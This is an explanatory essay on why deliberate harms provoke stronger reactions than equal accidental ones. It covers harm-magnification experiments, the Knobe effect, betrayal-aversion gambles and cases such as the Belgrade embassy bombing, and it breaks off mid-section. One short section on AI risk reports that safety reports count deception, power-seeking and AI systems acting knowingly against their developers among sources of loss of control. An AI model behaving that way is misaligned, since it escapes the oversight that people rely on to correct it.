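# Why intentional threats from adversaries feel worse than equivalent accidental harms

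## What counts as an equal harm, and how reactions to it are measured

People tend to react more strongly to an intentional harm than to an accidental one of the same size. Psychologists and economists have looked for this difference in estimates of damage, judgments of risk, payments for protection and support for policies. For example, an explosion that kills fifteen people at a chemical plant is likely to draw more anger and more public money if someone planted a bomb beside the tank than if a pressure valve failed, even if the same people die and the crater is the same size.

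That gap is an intent effect, meaning the difference in a stated reaction between an intended harm and an otherwise equal unintended one. Most of the difficulty is in deciding when two harms are otherwise equal.

### Matching the two explosions

A burst valve and a bomb count as equal harms only if they match on five points. The first is the number of deaths and injuries and the amount of property damage. The second, for future events, is probability. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a burst valve should be compared with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a bomb, because people who hear only "an accident" or "an attack" will assume their own odds. The third is who the victims are, since plant workers who accepted some danger differ from passers-by who accepted none. The fourth is timing, since fifteen deaths in one night differ from fifteen deaths spread over ten years. The fifth is what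 people can infer from the event about future danger.

This last condition is the hardest to meet, because a burst valve suggests that similar valves may fail, while a bomb suggests that the bomber may strike again. As an invented example, suppose 200 other plants use the same valve, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same explosion in the coming year. That gives 200 × 1/1,000 = 0.2 expected explosions and, at fifteen deaths each, three expected deaths. Now suppose the bomber is still free and has a one-in-five chance of striking once more that year, with the same toll. That is also 0.2 × 15 = 3 expected deaths. The expected harm for the year is then equal, so a stronger reaction to the bomb would need some other justification. If the bomber worked alone and died in the blast, the valve failure would imply more future harm than the bombing.

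Two harms that match perfectly at the start may not stay equal. Once engineers replace the valve, most of the danger is gone, but the bomber may be an adaptive adversary, meaning an opponent who changes target or method in response to defences.

Real events lack such figures, and investigators sometimes disagree about which version happened. In 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer plant in Texas set off an explosion that killed fifteen people, twelve of them first responders, and injured more than 260, according to Chemistry World's *Fire that caused West Fertilizer explosion was a 'criminal act'*. Two investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, Banks and Holmstrom, judged the fire accidental and suspected faulty wiring, as the Center for Public Integrity's *Right to Know* recounts. In May 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded that someone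 had set it, but named no suspect. ATF agents had reviewed more than 400 interviews and run tests at a fire laboratory, Texas Public Radio (2016) reported, and said they had eliminated all reasonable accidental and natural causes.

Attribution means deciding who or what caused an event, and whether anyone meant it. The death toll in West is the same whether the fire is attributed to bad wiring or arson, but the remaining danger is different. Bad wiring suggests a risk in other combustible wooden buildings without sprinklers, which the law did not require at the plant, while arson would mean that the person who set the fire is still at large.

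The ATF's finding also leaves intent partly unresolved, because a person who sets fire to a fertilizer store may not intend to kill anyone. Federal regulators had separately found that careless storage of potentially explosive material contributed to the blast, so the event may have involved both a crime and negligence. Banks thought the source of the fire mattered less than the conditions that let the explosion wreck 37 blocks of a small town. Much of the official response concerned those conditions. After the blast, the White House told several agencies to re-examine their rules on process safety and hazardous materials (Occupational Health & Safety, 2016).

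### From intended harm to natural hazard

Between the bomb and the valve there are intermediate cases, and experiments that offer only "on purpose" and "by accident" can blur them.

| Kind of harm | State of mind | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The agent aims at the harm | Someone plants a bomb to kill the night shift |
| Foreseen | The agent aims at something else but knows the harm will follow | The owner burns the plant for the insurance, knowing the night shift is inside |
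| Negligent | The agent should have seen the risk and took too little care | A manager skips the valve inspections |
| Accidental, without fault | Nobody aimed at the harm, and everyone took reasonable care | A properly inspected valve breaks from a hidden flaw in the metal |
| Natural | No agent produced the hazard | Lightning strikes the tank |

Criminal lawyers draw similar distinctions. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person causes a result purposely if that result is the person's "conscious object", and knowingly if the person is aware that it is practically certain to follow. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice such a risk but should have noticed it. In the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely". Below, "intentional harm" likewise means only harm that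 an agent meant to cause.

Accidental harm means harm nobody aimed at, including technical failure, whether or not someone was careless. Harm that someone foresaw but didn't aim at is treated separately, since few people would call it an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two wartime pilots. The terror bomber aims at civilian deaths to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine hold that this difference in aim can affect whether a raid is permissible, even when both raids kill the same number of people.

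Negligence is the biggest problem in measuring these reactions. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people who judge an unintended harm ask how likely the bad outcome was and whether the person took proper care. They also tend to infer more carelessness when the outcome is severe. If a story says only that a valve "failed" and fifteen people died, some participants will therefore suspect a careless manager. Unless the experimenter specifies that proper care was taken, the study compares malice with suspected negligence. That gap is probably smaller than the one between malice and pure chance.

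### Four different reactions

A "stronger reaction" to the bomb could be any of at least four things, and each calls for a different question.

One reaction researchers measure is how large people judge the damage to be. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske reported that people judge the same damage to be larger when someone intended it, an effect they call harm magnification. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes two of their measures. Participants in one study rated harm on a scale from 0 to 100. In another, they briefly saw an itemised list of losses and then estimated the total in dollars. Because the listed losses add up to a definite sum ($2,862), an experimenter can tell whether a dollar estimate is wrong and by how much, which isn't possible with a rating of 70 out of 100.

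Another measure is how likely people think a repeat is. Researchers can ask for a percentage, or for the number of attacks or accidents a person expects over the next ten years. Many risk studies instead ask for a general rating of risk, which tends to rise with dread. In risk research, dread means a cluster of qualities (catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal) that goes with high perceived risk. A general rating therefore doesn't show whether a person who rates a bomb as high risk thinks it is probable or horrible.

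Reactions can also be measured by how much people value prevention. Economists often express this as the value per statistical life, which is what people would pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. If each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $5 million and expect one fewer death. If intent affects how people value prevention, the figure would be higher for bombs than for valve failures at the same reduction in risk.

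Choices between gambles are a second way to measure what people will give up for protection. The minimum acceptable probability is the lowest chance of the good outcome at which a person prefers a gamble to a sure payment. Demanding better odds when the bad outcome would come from another person's choice than when it would come from a random draw is a sign of betrayal aversion, an extra reluctance to take a risk when the bad outcome would come from a person or safeguard one relied on. The term covers safeguards such as safety valves, so betrayal in this sense need not be intentional.

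The fourth reaction is a demand for action, such as prison, inspections, a new law or a military strike. Researchers can ask about each in surveys, and public budgets provide a rough, indirect measure.

Intent can affect one of these measures without affecting the others. Someone could put the damage from the bomb and the valve at the same sum, give both the same odds of recurring, offer the same money to prevent either, and still want the bomber in prison. Those answers are consistent, because imprisonment can serve a purpose for a bomber but not for a valve. Someone else might overestimate the bomb's damage by 50% and ask for no extra policing.

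Research on moral judgment gives some reason to expect such splits. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman about a woman named Jenny, who is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether it did. How wrong people thought Jenny's act was depended on her desire and belief and hardly at all on the burn, while how much they blamed her depended on all three. Kupfer and colleagues find the same pattern across a wider literature, with outcomes affecting judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness. Wrongness and blame are not among the four reactions above, so this is evidence by analogy. Still, if two judgments about one short story can depend on different things, a single question about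 "concern" over an attack is a poor guide to the other reactions.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* quotes Ames and Fiske as suggesting that intentional harms may attract more funding partly because of politics and moral reactions, and partly because "intent magnifies the perceived harms themselves". Only the second explanation involves a mistake about the size of the damage, and a budget alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

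### Gilbert's four features

The best-known popular statement of the puzzle comes from Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist. In 2006 an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked him why people were not more upset about global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore said. The newspaper published his answer on July 2, and he reproduced it the same day in a blog post on Random House's site, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that terrorism has all four while global warming has none.

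The first feature is a human agent with plans. People are social animals, Gilbert reasons, and understanding what others want and intend was crucial to survival, so even a small deliberate act catches attention that a huge accident does not. Second, the threat offends people's moral feelings, and the resulting anger or disgust pushes them to act. Third, it is close in time. Fourth, it changes the world quickly enough for people to notice. In a later talk with almost the same title, *It's the end of the world as we know it*, Gilbert sums up the features as "intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous". Accounts of the 2006 argument, such as NPR's *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, now use those four words, though the essay does not list the features in those words.

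Gilbert's essay reports no experiment, and Gilbert wrote that the answers "came quickly" once the editor had asked. Its main comparison cannot isolate intent, because terrorism and global warming differ on all four features. Gilbert also compares anthrax, which causes almost no deaths a year, with influenza, which causes a quarter to half a million. These two also differ in much besides intent, including how familiar they are and how bad a single release could be.

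The closest Gilbert comes to a matched pair is a thought experiment in which lightning brings two airplanes down on a New York skyscraper. He says few people would remember the date. The comparison holds the deaths, the victims and the timing roughly constant, but not the future risk. The attacks of September 11 revealed an organisation that was able and willing to try again, while two lightning strikes would have revealed very little about the following year. Some of the extra attention was therefore reasonable, and the example cannot show how much. In the later talk, Gilbert does cite laboratory work, including economic games in which people resent an unfair offer from a human player but not from a computer. The essay is best read as a four-part hypothesis that includes intent, and each part needs a test that holds the other three constant.

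### AI misuse and loss of control

The same question arises with artificial intelligence. AI misuse means the deliberate use of AI to do harm, chiefly by rival states and hostile groups. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside human control, with no person intending the resulting harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use.

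The two only partly resemble the bomb and the valve. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Its counterpart to the failed valve is a "mistake", in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm. It classes active loss of control as misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and it treats the AI itself as the adversary in such cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control.

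Other cases are more like the valve. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case the threat would again begin with a human attacker.

Misuse and loss of control also aren't matched in size or probability. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. An official who ranks misuse higher may be judging the odds differently rather than reacting to intent.

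## How judgments of intent and of damage shape each other

In harm magnification, people judge damage to be greater when they think it was intended. A bad result can also make people more likely to think that someone intended it. Both effects may influence an official who must respond to an explosion or a stray missile before anyone knows the cause. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately.

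### From intent to damage

The first test of harm magnification used a story about a chief executive whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Half the readers had no reason to think he had invested badly on purpose. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the others read that he had done so to make employees work harder for profits in future. The lost pay was the same in both versions, but among the 80 participants, those who read the intentional version rated the harm 39 percent higher, according to Scientific American.

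That result doesn't have to be a mistake. Employees of such a man can expect more cuts, and some will stop trusting him. A participant who counts those consequences is reasonably judging harm by more than the amount of pay lost.

The study of the water shortage leaves less room for this, because participants only had to add up numbers. Fifty-five people read about a town without enough water, then saw a list of losses, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, that totaled $2,862. Participants who thought nobody had meant to cause the shortage estimated the total at $2,753 on average, 4 percent too low. Those who read that a man had diverted the water on purpose estimated $5,120, 79 percent too high.

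Ames and Fiske tested two simple explanations for the gap. Participants might have guessed carelessly, but they still overestimated the losses when the researchers offered them money for accuracy. Participants might also have wanted to fine the man and included the fine in the only number they could give. But they still overestimated the losses when the researchers provided one space for the sum of the losses and another for punitive damages, which is money awarded to punish.

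Published descriptions disagree about the comparison group. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. A drought has no human agent, so if that was the comparison, part of the gap could come from a person's involvement in the shortage rather than from that person's intent. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015) later reported another experiment that reproduced the effect and ruled out one alternative explanation of the earlier results.

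The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Dollar guesses have no upper limit, so a few very high ones can raise the average. In a group of 27 people, roughly half the sample, one guess that was $30,000 too high would raise the mean by about $1,100. The 79 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much people generally inflate intended damage.

Other researchers have found an effect in the same direction using severity ratings. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave short stories about injuries and deaths to 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without a law degree. The main character caused the harm intentionally in half the stories and caused the same harm by accident in the other half. All three groups rated the intended harms as more severe on a scale from 1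 to 9. Intent accounted for about half of the variation in severity ratings (an eta squared of 0.51) after the analysis set aside stable differences between people.

Legal experience did not remove the effect. Judges and attorneys rated intended harms about as severely as the other participants did but rated accidental harms lower, so their gap between the two was wider. Baez and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a sign that expertise reduces bias against people who cause accidents. That is plausible for punishment, where the experts were also more lenient. It is less convincing for severity, because a death is equally severe whether or not someone meant it. The wording of the question may partly explain the gap. Participants rated how harmful the character's *action* was, and a lawyer could reasonably call a stabbing a more harmful kind of action than a fall that happens to kill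 someone.

Good intentions can also make a harm seem smaller. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* includes an experiment in which Black and White participants rated the harm done when a person adopted elements of another group's culture. The mean rating was 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in the control condition and 2.32 when the intentions were good, so bad intent moved the rating about twice as far as good intent did. But the harm in such cases is partly an insult, and whether a remark or a costume is insulting can depend on what the person meant by it. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether people would misjudge the cost of a damaged factory.

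Intent can affect how much people think a victim is able to suffer. Scientific American describes experiments by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania in which participants read about Ann, a hospital patient in a persistent vegetative state. In one pair of stories, a nurse cut off Ann's food supply, either intentionally or unintentionally. Participants credited Ann with more mental capacity when the nurse meant to do it. In related experiments, participants also attributed more awareness to a robot or a corpse if someone had mistreated it. Observers could therefore judge an intentional harm to be greater than a physically identical accidental one because they suppose the victim felt more.

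### When an intended harm hurts more

For the victim, the extra harm may be real. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, tested this with electric shocks. Each participant met a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers, and then sat alone in another room. On each trial, the participant saw two tasks on a screen and learned which one the partner had picked. One of the tasks was to receive a shock and rate the discomfort on a seven-point scale. The researchers had already set the voltage to a level that each participant found very uncomfortable.

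In the intentional condition, the partner chose the shock. In the unintentional condition, the partner chose a harmless task about musical pitch, but the participant knew the system would switch the choices without the partner's knowledge. Participants in both conditions expected the shock, so surprise cannot explain any difference between the conditions.

The two groups gave similar ratings in practice rounds, when a computer delivered the shocks. Afterwards, the 43 participants kept in the analysis rated intended shocks at 3.62 on average and unintended ones at 3.00. This difference is fairly large, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but because the sample was small, the reported figures are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.2 points. Unintended shocks also hurt less as the session went on, as repeated pain usually does, while intended shocks did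 not.

In the unintentional condition of the earlier study, the partner had tried to spare the participant, so that kindness, as well as the absence of malice, may have lowered the ratings. Gray's later experiments, described by Medical Xpress (2012), make this more likely. Participants received identical shocks, which hurt less when they believed their partner meant well.

Gray suggested an evolutionary reason for the extra pain. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that an accident will probably not happen again, but an intentional harm "may be the first of many", so it helps if the victim notices and responds. On this view, the pain partly reflects future danger. An analyst comparing threats could therefore count that danger twice by adding the chance of another attack to a damage figure that fear of another attack has already raised.

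Observers seem to expect intended acts to have this stronger effect. Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, found that people expect an outcome to produce stronger feelings when someone chooses it than when it happens at random. In their first study, participants thought another person would react more strongly to a video if that person had chosen it than if a computer had selected it at random. This was true of both pleasant and unpleasant videos.

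### Does the wish to blame explain it?

Ames and Fiske offered a different explanation. People who see an intentional harm want to blame someone, and they exaggerate the damage as they build a case. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* they reported that this motivation "fully mediated" the effect. A mediation analysis divides the effect of intent on the damage estimate into two parts:

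total effect = (a × b) + c′

Here *a* is how much the intentional version of the story raises the wish to blame, and *b* is how much the damage estimate rises with each extra unit of that wish among people who read the same version. *c′* is any remaining effect of intent. "Full" mediation usually means that *c′* was too small for the researchers to distinguish from zero.

The weak point is *b*, the effect of the wish to blame on the remembered losses. The researchers controlled which story each participant read, so they can be fairly confident that intent caused a stronger wish to blame, but they did not control that wish directly. Someone who misremembers the losses as $6,000 may want to blame the man more because the losses seem so large, which would reverse the causation. Some participants may also be harsher in general and give high answers to both questions. The small sample adds to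 the problem because the study could easily have missed a moderate direct effect of intent.

The 2015 paper provides better evidence for part of the explanation. In it, Ames and Fiske noted that psychologists had usually inferred the motive to blame from other answers, such as how blameworthy a person seemed. They borrowed methods from animal research, where scientists measure how much an animal wants something by how hard it works to get it. In one experiment, participants could choose among several appealing tasks. Those who had read about an intentional harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing than those who had read about an unintentional one. In another, they measured how much effort participants put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going.

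These experiments support *a*. They show that intent makes people want to blame, but not that this wish raises their damage estimates. In the later paper, Ames and Fiske say only that the motivation "may help to explain" magnification. A stronger test would hold intent constant and change only the wish to blame. For example, some participants could punish the man before adding up the losses. If the wish to blame drives the estimates, and punishing him satisfies it, their totals should be lower than those of the other participants.

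Neither explanation fits all the results. A wish to blame can't explain why people expect a pleasant video to have more effect when someone chooses it. Expecting stronger feelings could explain the ratings of the pay cut, but people don't need to imagine feelings to add $80 and $600. Both may contribute, with blame mattering more for sums of money and expected feelings for ratings of suffering.

### From damage to intent

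The best-known evidence for the reverse influence comes from a 2003 study by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. Some participants read a story in which the head of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". According to In-Mind, 82 percent said he had brought about the side effect intentionally when it was harmful, but only 23 percent said so when it was helpful.

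The man has the same attitude in both stories and aims at neither side effect. Psychologists call the difference in people's judgments the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It has replicated well, and a large pre-registered replication in 2018 found a bigger effect than the original study. Knobe also tried a military version, in which a lieutenant orders a squad to take a hill and says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 percent of participants said he put them there intentionally, but when it took soldiers out of the line of fire, 30 percent said he did that intentionally.

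The company head, like the plant owner who sets a fire for the insurance money, foresees the harm but doesn't aim at it. Many participants may use "intentionally" for anything a person does knowingly. That would explain why 82 percent called the harm intentional, but not why so few said the same of a helpful side effect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think people react to the breaking of any norm, moral or otherwise, and others think participants understand the question differently in the two stories. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and brain-imaging evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while a separate process, based on ideas about what is statistically normal, leads them to deny that good ones are. The three studies in *Cold Side-Effect Effect* found no such role for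 anger. However, participants who held the agent more responsible also saw more intent, so a wish to blame could still influence their judgments without anger.

There is also evidence that a bad impression of someone can change how people judge that person's state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke about a driver who causes an accident while speeding home. Although the driving and the accident were the same, participants attributed worse states of mind to him, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

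Other research concerns acts whose cause is unclear. In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave people short sentences about acts that are usually accidental but can be done on purpose, such as breaking a vase. Participants who had to answer quickly judged more of these acts to be intentional. Rosset argued that people have an "intentionality bias", meaning that they assume intent by default and need some effort to see an act as an accident instead. The bias remains in dispute, and in 2012 Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow published evidence against a general bias of this kind.

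Time pressure probably distorts these judgments most when the facts are ambiguous. Kupfer and colleagues report that people distracted by a second task can still tell whether a harm was intentional or accidental if the story makes this clear. But they judge accidents more harshly than undistracted people do, apparently because they give innocent intentions less weight. In the first hours after an explosion, though, people often have no clear account of its cause.

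People don't see intent behind every bad outcome. In *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, researchers asked participants to invent examples of unintentional acts, and most wrote about accidents with bad results. One described a man knocking a glass off the table at breakfast. Knobe's company head is different because he knew about the harm and went ahead.

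That condition is common in war, where commanders often approve strikes that they expect to kill civilians. Chu, Holmes and Traven tested the effect in a wartime setting with 783 US adults. A bad side effect raised the share of people who saw intent by 43 percentage points. The severity of the harm mattered much less, which suggests that people react mainly to whether a side effect is bad at all, and only a little to how bad it is.

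### How governments read their rivals

These experiments concern a single person with a known attitude. A government has to interpret another government, made up of thousands of people who may disagree, make mistakes or not know what their colleagues are doing. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders commonly see other states as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. Leaders deal with confusion in their own government every day but see much less of it in a rival's, so a blunder by a junior officer abroad can look like part of a plan.

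Jervis also argued that leaders whose interests are harmed tend to think the other side intended the harm, and overlook the possibility that it was a by-product of something else. This resembles the Knobe effect, although Jervis drew on diplomatic history rather than experiments. There are historical examples of leaders making this mistake, but it is hard to estimate from them how often it happens, because historians pay more attention to misreadings that led to a crisis than to the many incidents that officials correctly dismissed.

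Experiments on group membership give some support to the idea that rivals receive less benefit of the doubt. Staples and Plaks (2024), in *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, asked 1,451 people to judge characters who had caused a death. The researchers separately varied whether the character had the death in mind as a goal and whether the character had the means in mind. When only one was present, making intent ambiguous, participants judged members of a stigmatised racial group or an opposing political group more harshly. Kupfer and colleagues review other work in which strong US partisans reduced their blame less for an opponent than for an ally when they learned that a violation was accidental or had a good reason.

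Loyalty may also affect the estimate of damage. In a doctoral dissertation, Tang (2018) found that students who were more loyal to their university's basketball team saw more harm in a rival team's actions. Another study found a similar pattern among Americans who were more loyal to their country. These are correlations, so they don't establish that loyalty itself raises the estimate. People also tend to judge the same unethical act as more harmful when an organisation commits it than when an individual does, even if the harm is identical. Both patterns may apply to a hostile foreign state, since it is an outsider and an organisation.

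The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard it can be to settle a dispute over intent. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the embassy with five satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about twenty other people. President Clinton apologised and called the bombing a mistake. Crowds in several Chinese cities attacked American diplomatic buildings.

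The American government said the bomber's crew had hit the coordinates they received, but that the coordinates were wrong. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee in July 1999 that his agency had proposed the target, and that an officer had located it by an unsuitable method based on street addresses. Databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The CIA later dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others.

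The Chinese government found this explanation unconvincing. Its doubts were understandable, since the United States had advanced satellites and very accurate weapons, and American diplomats had visited the embassy. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported, citing unnamed NATO officials, that the attack was deliberate because the embassy was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. American and British officials denied it. A *New York Times* investigation in 2000 found no evidence of a deliberate attack and described a series of errors.

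The public evidence suggests the embassy was hit by mistake. The American account describes a specific chain of failures, while the case for a deliberate attack relies mainly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published an order to hit the embassy. Still, much of the American account came from the agency responsible for the error, so Chinese officials had good reason to want independent confirmation.

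The accuracy of the bombs was weaker evidence of intent than it seemed. It made it likely that the pilot hit the point planners had chosen, but it was no evidence that the planners knew what stood there. An observer who inferred a deliberate attack on China from the accuracy of the strike had to assume that the people who chose the coordinates, the people who kept the databases and the people who approved the target all shared the same knowledge. Jervis thought leaders overestimate this kind of coordination. Even a deliberate choice by someone in the CIA would not have meant that the president intended to attack the embassy.

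We cannot conclude from the Belgrade embassy bombing that psychological bias caused the Chinese reaction. Relations between China and the United States were already tense, China opposed the NATO campaign, and any state would treat an attack on its embassy as serious. An unbiased official with the same information might also have suspected a deliberate attack.

### Could the two effects feed each other?

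Together, the two tendencies could form a loop. An official who sees serious damage might suspect that a rival caused it deliberately. That suspicion makes the damage seem worse, which strengthens the suspicion. Each step would feel to the official like a response to evidence, even though no new evidence had arrived.

The theory of dyadic morality provides a basis for this idea. It holds that people understand wrongdoing as a pair, an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it, and tend to fill in whichever is missing. According to *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), people treat suffering as evidence of intent, even when they have explicit information to the contrary. Perceived intent in turn gives a small harm "disproportionate moral weight". This last effect only partly matches harm magnification, because moral weight isn't the same as estimated damage.

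It is often reasonable to treat damage as evidence of intent. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in ten border incidents is deliberate, and that half of the deliberate incidents kill someone but only one in twenty accidental ones does. Out of 1,000 incidents, 100 are deliberate and 50 of those are deadly, while 900 are accidental and 45 of those are deadly. A death therefore raises the chance that the incident was deliberate from 10 percent to about 53 percent (50 out of 95). The mistake comes when an observer infers intent from the death, raises the estimate of the damage because of that intent, and then treats the higher estimate as further evidence of intent.

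The size of this effect depends on how strongly each judgment influences the other. Suppose the true damage is 100 units and certainty about intent would raise an official's estimate to 180, roughly as in the study of the water shortage. If the official starts with a 30 percent suspicion of intent, and partial suspicion has a proportional effect, the estimate rises to 100 + (0.30 × 80) = 124. Now suppose every extra 100 units of perceived damage adds 25 percentage points to the suspicion. The extra 24 units raise the suspicion to 36 percent, which raises the damage estimate to about 129. The increases get smaller with each round, and the figures settle at a suspicion of 37.5 percent and an estimate of 130. This feedback adds 6 units to the 24 that came from the original suspicion.

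If perceived damage adds only 5 percentage points of suspicion per 100 units, the estimate settles at 125 and the loop adds just 1 unit. Suspicion would keep rising towards certainty only if both links were much stronger. The wartime experiment by Chu, Holmes and Traven suggests that the link from damage to intent is weak, since people's judgments of intent depended much more on whether the side effect was bad than on how severe it was. An official who already knows that an event is bad may see little extra intent in it after raising the damage estimate. The loop therefore probably adds little when people judge a single event, and the larger errors may come from each effect on its own. The loop could matter more over a series of incidents, if officials carry suspicion from one into the next.

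No published experiment appears to have tested whether judgments of intent and damage reinforce each other in the same people. Ames and Fiske specified the intent and measured perceived damage, while Knobe specified the outcome and measured perceived intent. To test this, researchers would need to leave the cause unclear, vary the damage, and ask participants to judge intent and damage repeatedly without giving them new information. If the judgments do reinforce each other, both should rise together over time. The researchers would also need a group that makes only one of the two judgments, because asking about intent might make people suspicious.

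### Differences between cultures

Most of these experiments used participants from the United States or other industrialised countries. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on political hostility, reports that intentional violations draw more blame than unintentional ones across cultures, even when the unintentional act has severe consequences. This pattern therefore seems widespread, but its strength varies a great deal.

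In 2016, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues compared moral judgments in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers, with those in two Western communities. Participants judged people who had broken a norm in stories that included theft, physical violence and the poisoning of a water supply. Intentions made some difference to moral judgments in every society, but the size of the difference varied widely. The societies also varied in which excuses people accepted and for which violations. Barrett and colleagues suggested that the strong emphasis on intent in large industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

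Kupfer and colleagues link such differences to several features of social life, including how easily people can leave old relationships and form new ones, and "opacity of mind", the view in some societies that nobody can really know, or should speak about, what another person is thinking. They argue that people pay attention to intentions when the information is worth the effort of finding it. The outcome may be a more practical basis for judgment when intentions are hard to discover, or when the group mainly needs compensation for a loss.

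Barrett and colleagues studied moral judgments and did not ask people to add up losses. Someone who thinks an intentional theft is no worse than an accidental one might still overestimate the value of the stolen goods, though that seems unlikely if harm magnification comes from a wish to blame. Running a version of the water-shortage study in several of these societies would help separate the two explanations. If blame is the cause, people should overestimate least where intent has the least effect on blame.

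## Betrayal aversion: why people avoid risks that depend on someone they must trust

People usually estimate damage or assign blame after a harm has happened. Intent can also matter beforehand, when someone decides whether to accept a risk. A manager who hires a night guard for a chemical plant takes a small risk that the guard will sabotage a tank, and may mind that risk more than an equal risk that lightning will strike it.

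This is an example of betrayal aversion. Economists have measured it with gambles for small sums. They keep the prizes the same and change only who or what decides the outcome.

### One gamble in three versions

Bohnet and Zeckhauser devised the standard experiment in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004). Each participant chose between a certain $10 and a risk that paid either $15 or $8. In the version called the trust game, a second person decided which amount the risk paid. That person could share the money equally, so that both received $15, or take $22 and leave the participant with $8. If the participant chose the certain $10, the second person also received $10. The two played only once and anonymously, so the second person had no reputation to protect.

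In another version, a shared lottery, a draw of marbles from a bowl replaced the second person's decision, but that person still received $15 or $22. Another group faced a private lottery, with the same $15 or $8 and nobody else involved.

The shared lottery is the important comparison because it also determines another person's payoff. Someone might avoid the trust game because they would envy the other person's $22, or enter it because they would enjoy making a stranger richer. Both feelings could arise equally in the shared lottery, so they can't explain why people would treat the two differently.

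Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each person for a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which that person would take the risk. In the lotteries, the real probability was in a sealed envelope taped to the blackboard, while in the trust game it was the proportion of second players in the session who had chosen to share. If the real probability was at least as high as a participant's minimum, the gamble went ahead. Otherwise the participant received $10.

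This arrangement gives people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who would accept a 40 percent chance but asks for 60 percent will miss a gamble they wanted if the real figure is 50 percent. If they ask for only 20 percent, they may end up in a gamble at 30 percent that they didn't want. In the trust game, 9 of the 31 second players (29 percent) chose to share, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser used the same figure for the lotteries.

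### What the minimum should be

Consider a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff. If *p* is the probability of receiving $15, this person is indifferent between the gamble and the certain $10 when

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

The left side simplifies to 8 + 7p, so

p = (10 − 8) / (15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 29 percent

Now suppose that being betrayed feels as bad as losing a further *b* dollars. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − b instead of 8, and the equation becomes

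15p + (8 − b)(1 − p) = 10

p = (2 + b) / (7 + b)

If *b* is $1, the minimum rises to 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Even a small betrayal cost matters a good deal because the bad outcome pays only $2 less than playing safe.

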